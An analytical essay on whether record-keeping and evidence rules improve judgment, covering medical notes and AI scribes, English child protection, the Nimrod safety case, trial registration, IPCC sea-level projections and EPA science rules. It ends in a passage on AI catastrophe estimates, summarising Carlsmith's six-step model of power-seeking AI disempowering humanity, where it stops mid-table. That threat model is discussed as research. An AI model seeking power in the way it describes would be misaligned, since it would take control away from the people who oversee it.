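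These figures show how much time records take, but not whether keeping them makes doctors' judgments better or worse, because none of the studies checked the diagnoses. A doctor who spends 8 minutes on the record might be entering billing information, or she might be learning that a drug she was about to prescribe made the patient ill last year. The doctors in Verma and colleagues' study spent about 38% of their time on the system reviewing charts, at least early in the academic year, so part of the "documentation burden" is reading what colleagues wrote. Comparing the clinicians at 20% with those at 50% wouldn't show the effect on judgment either, since the second group may have had sicker patients.

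Doctors copy much of the text in their notes. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article about neurology notes, cites a study of over 26,000 physician notes in which doctors had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere in the record and imported 35%, including medication lists. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* analyzed more than 100 million notes and found that over half of the text was duplicated, about half of it from the writer's own notes and half from other people's.

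According to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, notes at one academic medical center became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018, and the share of text repeated from the patient's previous note rose by 11 percentage points. If a typical note had 1,000 words in 2009, 45% of them repeated, it would have 1,600 words by 2018, 56% of them repeated. The amount of new text would have grown from 550 words to about 700. But the next doctor would have to find it among 900 repeated words instead of 450.

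Some clinicians think copying also displaces reasoning. One doctor quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* wrote that "copy and paste replacing documentation of clinical reasoning is rife", and another said copying often perpetuates wrong information. Pasted text can describe examinations that never took place. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites research linking bloated records to delayed or incorrect decisions.

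Doctors have had good reasons to write this way. For years after 1995, American doctors' pay for a visit depended partly on how many listed items they documented. Their training also taught them that "if it wasn't documented, it wasn't done", so they record problems the patient doesn't have. Fear of lawsuits is an obvious reason to follow this rule, although the neurology article attributes the habit more to payment and tradition. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician found an AI tool's notes valuable but complained that it "simply cannot create a final note product appropriate for closure and billing", which suggests that a note good enough for patient care may still not meet billing requirements.

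Copying can help patients too. An allergy matters as much on the fortieth visit as on the first, and copying it into each new note keeps it visible. The study of 100 million notes calls duplication a rational response to a badly designed system, and warns that hospitals couldn't safely ban it without larger changes. Written notes also give patients a chance to correct mistakes that would otherwise stay in the doctor's head, though patients in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* found it frustrating to feel they had to speak up to make sure copied histories were accurate.

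### AI tools that write the notes

An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors who used either of two such tools, DAX and Nabla, reported better well-being than doctors who used neither. Those who used DAX also reported a lighter task load.

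AI scribes appear to save less time in real clinics than in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians in simulated appointments spent 36.3% of the time on notes without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the appointments weren't significantly shorter, partly because the clinicians had to check and edit the drafts. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Compared with the others, the adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or about 3% of that time.

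*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* includes a comparison of 3,442 physicians in which the tool may have saved only 12 seconds per note. The time spent on each note fell by 30 seconds for physicians who used a scribe, from 5.3 minutes to 4.8, but it also fell by 18 seconds for colleagues who didn't, from 5.0 minutes to 4.7. Attributing the full 30 seconds to the scribe would therefore overstate its benefit.

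AI scribes can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make things up. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* says researchers still need to find out how such errors affect patients' safety and health. A scribe also works from what people say aloud, so it can't record a suspicion the doctor keeps to herself. If the inquiry used one when interviewing the AI researcher, she would have less to type, but someone would still have to ask her why she thinks nobody will stop a dangerous system.

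### Recording in English child protection

Social workers have to judge whether a child is safe at home, often from ambiguous signs and with parents who may be hiding something. In 2010 the UK government asked Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review how England's child protection system could help them do this well. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) concluded that the system had become too focused on following procedures and keeping records to prove it.

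She explains that after a child dies, the warning signs seem obvious to people who know the outcome, so the official inquiry tends to blame human error. It then adds a few rules, puts more pressure on staff to follow them and recommends closer monitoring. Each addition makes sense on its own, but after several decades of inquiries social workers had so many rules that they struggled to concentrate on the children.

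Munro also draws on Power's work on auditing. Auditors used to listen to people explain how they had done their work, but to save time and money they moved to checking an organization's internal controls, which made written records much more important. Managers had their own reason to welcome the change, because they can make sure staff fill in forms but can't make sure a parent won't hurt a child. An agency that had followed the correct procedures could defend itself when something went wrong. Munro thinks this defense was a trap, because it led agencies to tighten their procedures instead of learning whether they were helping.

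In 2009 the public learned that some social workers were spending up to 80% of their time on paperwork. The average was presumably lower. Munro says the burden had grown so gradually that it was hard for the people involved to notice. She also found that more procedure led to less time with families, lower job satisfaction and higher staff turnover. Each of these could make judgments worse. For example, a social worker who replaces a colleague has to get to know the family from scratch, and may have only the forms to go on.

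Munro's evidence is some of the most direct testimony about defensive documentation. She met 250 children and young people, consulted local authorities and received around 550 responses to a survey. People who were fed up with forms may have been especially likely to respond, and she didn't compare judgments made under heavy and light recording requirements. She also found that local agencies varied a lot, and that some had resisted the pressure to document defensively.

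Munro says that some effects of the extra rules were "undoubtedly" beneficial, and that agencies' failure to share information often contributed to poor assessments of risk. Most hospitals and doctors' offices now flagged children who had a child protection plan, the formal plan for a child at risk of serious harm. Such a flag might help a doctor treating an unfamiliar child with a broken arm.

A doctor might be too reassured when a child had no child protection plan. Local boards hold a serious case review when a child dies or is seriously harmed and abuse or neglect may be involved. Of the children in the reviews from 2007 to 2009, 72% had never had a plan. Some professionals preferred to phone the local authority because a conversation gave them context that a flag left out, though they might have to wait a long time for an answer. Munro found the arguments for and against a national database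 of plans finely balanced and didn't recommend one.

Munro recommended that the government keep the rules that agencies need in order to work together and remove much of the rest. Social workers had to complete an "initial" assessment and then a "core" one, each with its own deadline. She wanted to abolish this distinction, the deadlines and nationally designed forms. She wanted inspectors to check whether children were getting effective help, and reviews of serious cases to examine why people's mistakes had made sense to them at the time. She also called for better training and a career path that let experienced social workers keep working with families. She warned the government not to adopt only some of these changes, because cutting rules without building a system in which people learn from mistakes wouldn't produce the intended improvements.

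The UK government (2011) welcomed the Munro review and pointed out that, unlike its predecessors, it hadn't been an immediate response to a specific crisis. The Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* objected that the review put the burden back on front-line social workers without giving them more staff, time or money. In 2013 the government replaced the two assessments with a single one, but gave social workers at most 45 working days to complete it. It also appointed a chief social worker for children and families, as Munro had suggested. None of this shows whether social workers' judgments became more accurate.

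### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says it should answer five questions:

- What is the system, and how will people use it?
- What could go wrong?
- How bad could it be?
- What has anyone done about it, or what could they do?
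- What happens if it goes wrong anyway?

Britain's nuclear industry has had to produce safety cases since 1965. Offshore oil companies had to do the same after 1988, when an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases are based on the idea that the people who run a dangerous operation understand it better than a regulator does, so they should have to show that it is safe instead of just following a list of rules.

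The argument must show why the evidence supports the conclusion. The manual compares this to a trial, where a defense lawyer can't win by handing the jury a pile of documents. By this standard, the AI researcher could attach forty pages of sources to her 50% estimate and still fail to justify it if she never explained why they support 50% and not 20%.

### The Nimrod aircraft

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official investigation. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during midair refueling, leaked into a compartment and ignited on a hot pipe. Engineers had introduced the underlying design flaws in three stages between about 1969 and 1989, and the Nimrod's safety case was the best chance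 to find them.

BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, another defense company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. They thought they were writing down what everyone already knew. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrods' base took part, and few even knew the safety case existed, though they could have corrected some of its errors immediately.

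| What the safety case said | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The hot pipe was only in use while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
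| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

The Military Aviation Authority notes that the false claim about fire suppression may have done further damage by giving people a reason to stop worrying about fire.

BAE Systems didn't finish the analysis, leaving 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230. According to the review's executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards it had left open, and gave the impression at handover meetings that the work was complete. The project team didn't read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of them. The project team then went through the remaining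 hazards and wrongly classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash. Munro's warning about hindsight applies to this claim, since the fatal hazard looks more obvious now than it did among all the others before the crash. But someone had recorded that the compartment had a fire suppression system when it had none, and an engineer could have found the error by looking. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave also blamed years of spending cuts and reorganization that distracted the ministry from safety. If the Nimrod's replacement had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have stopped flying before 2006.

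The reports had also correctly recorded that nobody had finished assessing the fire hazard. A reviewer who read them could have asked about it, much as the experienced audit managers in the fraud experiment corrected their juniors' ratings. After the crash, the paperwork presumably helped investigators work out who had done what. The review criticized three people at BAE Systems, three on the project team and two at QinetiQ for their parts in the safety case.

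### Better safety cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called them "invaluable" but said they could become a "comfort blanket" (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He had found that military safety cases were often long, obscure and expensive, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of them, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the conclusions were right.

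He proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that the aircraft was safe. The armed forces and their regulator would write the documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case, kept up to date for as long as the aircraft was in service.

Some evidence for involving employees came from an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Senior railway executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' input was. A railway inspector testified that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". These are opinions, but the witnesses had seen both approaches.

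The military's regulator later found that too many safety cases were still just stores of evidence with no argument connecting them. It now refuses to provide a template, because people might fill it in without thinking. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has added an appendix on the Nimrod's failings to its guidance for inspectors. Regulators seem to have taken the criticism seriously, but box-ticking appears to have continued even after 14 deaths and a damning report.

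### The failures that inquiries see

Inquiries usually follow a disaster. If an engineer writing a safety case notices a hot pipe next to a fuel tank and has it moved, the plane doesn't crash and nobody investigates. Even Munro, whose review didn't follow a particular death, relied partly on reviews of cases in which children had died or suffered serious harm.

Suppose investigators look into 10 accidents among 1,000 systems and find careless safety cases behind 8 of them. How damning this is depends on how common careless safety cases are among all 1,000 systems.

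| Careless safety cases among the 1,000 systems | Accident rate with a careless case | Accident rate with a careful case |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |
| 100 | 8 in 100, or 8% | 2 in 900, or about 0.2% |

Suppose 1,000 systems have safety cases, 10 of the systems have accidents, and 8 of those 10 had careless safety cases. If 800 of the 1,000 safety cases are careless, the systems with careless ones have accidents at the same rate as the rest. If only 100 are careless, those systems have accidents 36 times as often, though this could be because careless organizations also neglect maintenance. Inquiries into the 10 accidents would find the same thing either way. They also couldn't show how many accidents there would have been without any safety cases.

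The paper *Safety Cases* discusses which research methods could produce evidence that safety cases work. One option would be to pick safety cases at random, including those for systems that have never had an accident, and compare them with the actual equipment. Reviewers could count the false statements, as Haddon-Cave did for the Nimrod, and the hazards that someone fixed because of what they found while writing. The inquiry could similarly check a random sample of its experts' records against their sources and ask each expert what, if anything, she changed because she had to write down her judgment.

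## How evidence rules changed what was published or used

When an institution adopts an evidence rule, researchers can compare what it published before and after, including all the cases in which nothing went wrong. This comparison can show whether the findings changed after the rule. Showing that they became more accurate is harder, because other things change at the same time and nobody may know the right answer for decades.

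### Declaring a trial's main outcome

A clinical trial can measure dozens of things, such as deaths, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one of them. If researchers check ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. They could then write the paper as if they had planned to focus on that measure all along, and a reader would have no way to tell.

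Registration is meant to prevent this. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers state a trial's purpose, design and primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Researchers had registered every trial published from 2000 onward before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

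| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Kaplan and Irvin think registration may have contributed. Their best evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that they hadn't declared as primary. If they had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the two that did succeed are among the 12. That is almost the same share as before 2000.

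Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the drop in positive results. About the same share of trials used placebos in both periods (60% and 64%), so the drop probably didn't come from comparing new drugs with effective older ones instead. Drug companies helped with nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Unpublished trials probably don't explain the drop either, since researchers publish nearly all trials this expensive.

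A change in what the trials measured doesn't fully explain the drop in the share that found a benefit. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials mainly measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving anyone's life. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. But among the trials that mainly measured deaths, heart attacks and other serious illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

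Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop in success rates, and other explanations are possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Low success rates are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials favored the treatment on the primary outcome. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* found that the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after registration had become normal. Those trials were getting larger, though the earliest period included only five of them.

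ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding. Most of those researchers therefore probably registered their trials after starting work, although they may not have known their results yet.

Even so, this is the strongest case for mandatory records. Registration directly blocks a known way of producing false findings, and it takes little work. The 12 unplanned benefits also remained in the published papers, so readers could treat them as leads to follow up. Accuracy very likely improved in one respect, because a benefit on the "primary outcome" was now less likely to be a chance result picked from many.

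But the record works this way only because researchers make it before they know the result, so they can't shape it to fit. The AI researcher, however, already had her 10% figure.

### The missing ice in the 2007 sea-level projections

Sea level rises when seawater warms and expands, when ice on land melts, and when glaciers flow faster and dump more ice into the ocean. By 2007, scientists had seen glaciers speed up in Greenland and Antarctica, but their models couldn't reproduce this acceleration.

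The IPCC bases its assessments on published research. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, assuming that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003. In a passage reproduced by RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, the panel explained that the models left out the full effects of changes in ice flow "because a basis in published literature is lacking". If the extra flow grew in line with temperature, the top of the range would increase by 10 to 20 centimeters. The panel said it couldn't exclude larger values and understood too little to say how likely they were.

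This decision looks stranger given the panel's 2001 judgment that a rapid response of the ice sheets was "very unlikely" this century. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that new observations had raised the possibility again. The evidence had become more worrying, yet the top of the published range fell from 88 centimeters in 2001 to 59 in 2007. The 2007 report explains in a footnote that the two ranges would have been similar if both reports had treated uncertainty in the same way, but anyone who compared only the headline numbers would have thought that the danger had shrunk.

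The panel had reasons for caution. Jonathan Gregory, one of the report's authors, told Scienceline (2007) that some scientists thought the recent thinning might be a "transient" effect unrelated to global warming. A few years of observations are a poor basis for a hundred-year forecast. If the panel had made up a figure for the ice, critics could fairly have accused it of false precision.

Some readers noticed the gap. Scienceline's reporter gave the range and mentioned the missing ice flow in the next sentence, but wrote that the panel had omitted ice flow altogether. The panel had included flow at recent rates, so even an attentive reader could misunderstand what was missing.

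In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that the panel's emphasis on consensus drew attention to expected outcomes, which then became "anchored via numerical estimates in the minds of policy-makers". They argued that, now that governments accepted the basic science, it was equally important to tell them about extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out. The paper is a two-page commentary that did not survey policymakers, so it records a fear among experienced climate scientists but doesn't establish how often such anchoring happened.

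In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), other scientists objected to "several misleading statements" in the criticism, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. If the panel left the number out because nobody had published one, the cause was an evidence rule, and a committee less eager to agree would have faced the same problem.

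A rule that relies on published work also passes on any bias in what scientists publish. The climate scientist James Hansen suspected such a bias. Hansen (2007) recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Hansen also believed that scientists who downplayed the dangers of climate change had more success getting funding. This is one person's impression, but if it's right, the published literature would have leaned toward low estimates before the IPCC's authors read any of it.

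A published figure appeared soon after the panel's 2007 report. In September 2008, Tad Pfeffer and two colleagues estimated that, allowing for faster ice flow, the sea would rise by between 80 centimeters and 2 meters by 2100. RealClimate (2008) reported that they suggested 80 centimeters as the default. A careful reader of the 2007 report could have reached almost the same number by adding the panel's extra 20 centimeters to its 59, but the 2-meter figure would have been new to any reader.

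It's too early to say whether leaving out the ice made the projection for the 2090s less accurate. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, cites a study that found that the sea rose 3.2 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0. But a century at that rate would add 32 centimeters, well within the 2007 range. The projection's accuracy will depend mainly on how much the rise speeds up.

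Later reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made more use of expert judgment. The 2013 report included an allowance for rapid ice flow and projected that sea level would rise 52 to 98 centimeters by 2100 if emissions were very high. This was the 90% range from the models, but the authors judged that the models might be missing something, so they called it only "likely", meaning there was at least a 66% chance that the rise would fall within it.

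In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 under very high emissions, based on processes that it understood reasonably well. It warned separately that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 meters. For the less certain processes, it partly used a study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for probabilities and given more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. The panel marked the 2-meter figure "low confidence" and showed it as a dashed line on the same chart as the other projections, so policymakers could see both the figure and how little support it had.

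### The EPA's transparency rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases many of its pollution limits on studies of people's health. Researchers usually promise to keep participants' medical records private, so outsiders can't download the data and repeat the analysis. Supporters of a stricter rule called this "secret science". Pollution limits can cost companies billions of dollars. Journal reviewers rarely check the raw data, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

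The EPA proposed a rule on its use of scientific studies in April 2018 and revised it in 2020. One draft would have stopped the agency from considering most studies whose raw data weren't available, according to The Scientist's *EPA Plans Modifications to Controversial Transparency Proposal*. The milder final version, published on January 6, 2021, required officials to give greater weight to studies whose key data the public could check, and let the agency's head make exceptions.

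The editors of *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell* and other journals warned that the agency might dismiss "foundational science from years past" on air and water quality. The Environmental Defense Fund, which sued to stop the rule, pointed out in *EPA Wipes Trump-Era Censored Science Rule from the Books* that privacy law often forbids researchers to release the data. Researchers planning a new study could ask participants for permission to share their records, but for a study finished 30 years ago they would have to track the participants down, and many would be dead.

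The best-known example is the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993. They followed about 8,000 adults and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. Industry groups demanded the data. Harvard instead gave confidential access to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the EPA and car manufacturers fund jointly. In 2000, the team reported that it had largely confirmed the original results.

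This case gives some support to both sides. Critics of secret science were right that someone independent should check a study this important. But the check didn't require anyone to publish the participants' records, and a rule that discounted studies with private data would have discounted a finding that held up.

The rule lasted 26 days. Chief Judge Brian Morris first found that EPA had wrongly treated it as a matter of internal procedure, so the agency couldn't bring it into force immediately. The new Biden administration then asked the court to throw the rule out. According to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule*, its lawyers argued that the agency had lacked the authority to issue it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana granted the request in *Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021).

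The judge therefore never had to decide whether the rule would have led to better science. The rule was also in force too briefly to show which studies officials would have set aside. The case is good evidence of what people expected from a retrospective data rule, but not of the effects of such a rule.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that covers every federal agency. It defines good science by nine features, including reproducibility, transparency, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings "to the extent practicable" and document how uncertainty carries through their models. They don't have to discard studies that use private data.

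Some of the order's complaints are reasonable. For example, the National Marine Fisheries Service had justified restrictions on lobster fishing with a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court overturned its opinion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, supported the order in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, arguing that the public, "including leading scientific experts", should be able to assess how agencies use science.

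Agencies may now rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. This is nearly the opposite of what Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted from the IPCC. An official who worries about a 2-meter rise could still argue that the scenario is pertinent, but she would have to convince her superiors.

The order requires each agency to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, and the appointee may consult scientists but doesn't have to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* warns that appointees can now label inconvenient research "misconduct". This warning goes further than the order's text, which limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and excludes honest differences of opinion.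 But it's reasonable to worry about who will apply the definition.

Some of the effects so far look useful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported in September 2026 that its revised policy supports registering study plans in advance and reporting results that show no effect. HHS (2026) also reported that the National Institutes of Health has begun paying for independent teams to repeat important studies. EPA published its plan for assessing the risks of fluoride before carrying out the assessment, so readers can compare the final result with the plan.

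EPA hasn't shown that its new processes improve its findings. According to its *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), which covers the six months to the end of January, the agency was still working out how to measure their effectiveness. The report also lists the creation of a new science office as progress toward "collaborative and interdisciplinary" science. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, point out that this office replaced EPA's main research arm and has about 1,200 fewer employees.

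Gehrke and Pacenza work for a group that monitors federal websites, and they give several examples of officials citing the order when they removed or cast doubt on research:

- The government's main climate website, climate.gov, began redirecting visitors in June 2025, with a banner that cited the order but didn't explain what the site had done wrong.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on autism to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based claim, because studies haven't ruled out the possibility. Decades of research have found no link, and no study could rule out every possible one.
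- EPA proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, and suggested that newer studies had discredited the earlier ones. Gehrke and Pacenza say that consultants to the chemical industry carried out the newer studies with industry money.

If they are right about ethylene oxide, EPA ignored the order's own standard on conflicts of interest. But they set out to document suppression, so their list doesn't show how often the order led officials to improve an analysis. The order's effects are also hard to separate from those of other changes at the time. PEER (2026), an advocacy group for government environmental staff, found that EPA scientists published about 17% fewer peer-reviewed studies in 2025 than in 2024. But the agency had also been cutting staff, which would reduce publications under any evidence rule.

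### Replacing an uncertain number with a blank

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said it did so because its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", which mattered more now that emissions had fallen so far (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). It's unclear whether the 2025 order influenced the decision, though a spokesperson defending it to ABC News (2026) spoke of "relying on gold standard science".

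The worry about precision is legitimate, but EPA still counts what its rules cost companies. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year and have health benefits worth between $150 million and $600 million. The range is wide, but the benefits exceed the cost at either end. If EPA leaves the benefits out, the totals show a $100 million cost and no benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* makes this objection and calls the result an unbalanced assessment.

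EPA answered that it still considers health even when it doesn't put a dollar value on it, and that it would keep reporting how much pollution each rule prevents. Harvard's Salata Institute notes that readers can infer almost nothing about health from tons of emissions until someone works out who breathes them in. In May 2026, EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that the agency was developing a better method, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Until that method is ready, officials have to weigh a rule's exact cost against health benefits that have no dollar figure.

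### Timing, cost and visibility

These rules differ in ways that matter more than how strict they were.

| Rule | What people had to provide | When | Who bore the cost | What happened to the excluded material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | The main outcome | Before publication, and ideally before the trial | Researchers, who lost the freedom to choose a flattering result | It stayed in the paper as a secondary result |
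| IPCC, 2007 | Published support for a number | During the assessment | Planners who needed to know how bad things could get | It appeared in a note but not in the range |
| EPA rule, 2021 | Data that the public could check | Often decades after the study | Authors of older studies, and people whom the resulting limits would have protected | Studies would have stayed in journals but counted for less |
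| Executive order, 2025 | Data, models, uncertainties and the likelihood of scenarios | Before, during and after the work | Agency staff, and people who used the information that agencies removed | It varied, and some web pages disappeared |

Timing affects how easily people can abuse a rule. When the NHLBI's researchers declared their outcomes, neither they nor the agency knew which drugs would look bad under the rule. By 2018, everyone involved in the EPA dispute knew which famous studies had private data and which regulations relied on those studies. Some supporters of the EPA's rule may have cared only about good science, but they couldn't easily prove it, because the rule would have weakened regulations that many of them already disliked.

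The work of documentation also fell on different people. A heart researcher who registers a trial spends a few hours on it, and her later claims become more credible. A retired epidemiologist would have had to do far more work for the EPA, with nothing to gain, and might have failed anyway. When the burden is this uneven, we can infer more from a missing record about the study's age or privacy law than about whether the finding is true.

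To find out whether any of these rules improved accuracy, we would have to follow up on what they excluded. An independent check confirmed the Six Cities findings, so discounting them would have made the EPA's evidence worse. Pfeffer's team published a figure for the missing ice a year after the IPCC said it had nothing to rely on, but we won't know how accurate the figure was until late this century. For the 12 heart trials with unplanned benefits, we could check whether later trials that declared those benefits as their primary outcome found them again. Registration would have kept false findings out of the headlines if most of the benefits failed to reappear, but delayed some useful treatments if most held up.

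## Published estimates of AI catastrophe and the records behind them

Apart from the legal duties that some AI companies have, no common rule applies to publishing estimates of AI catastrophe. Some people give only a number, while others attach dozens of pages of argument.

When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she said her p(doom) was only 15% and considered this techno-optimistic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who recount this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would expect an optimist's estimate to be about a thousand times lower. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the world, have both put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Someone who hears only these numbers can't tell whether Khan and Hinton were estimating the same event or considering the same period.

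Surveys collect many estimates of AI catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, also had participants spend months trying to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. The organizers published the participants' reasons in detail. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a median of 0.38%.

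Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament's transparency but not the reasons forecasters gave. One forecaster might imagine an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, while another might imagine it looking for resources in space and leaving us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such speculation is any better than an ordinary person's. They could judge the reasons only because the organizers had published them.

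### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate with stated steps is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He examined one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and gave each step a probability given that the earlier ones had happened.

| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
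| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
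| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the steps.

He explains some steps in more depth than others. For the fourth, he weighs the chance that early accidents would prompt a response against competition between developers and weak international cooperation. The first depends on his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't discuss in the report, and he says he hasn't thought about the last one very much. A strict reviewer would probably not accept those two steps without more explanation.

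Carlsmith is open about weaknesses in his estimate that a bare "5%" would have hidden. The result ranges from about 1% with optimistic figures for the steps to about 40% with pessimistic ones. Even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, and that this probably affects his judgment in ways he can't fully correct.

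Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but he thought that number was much too low and put the risk at about 77%. He broke his estimate into three steps that match a shorter version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix, so we can replace one of Carlsmith's figures with Soares's and see how Carlsmith's total changes.

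| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's figure for this step |
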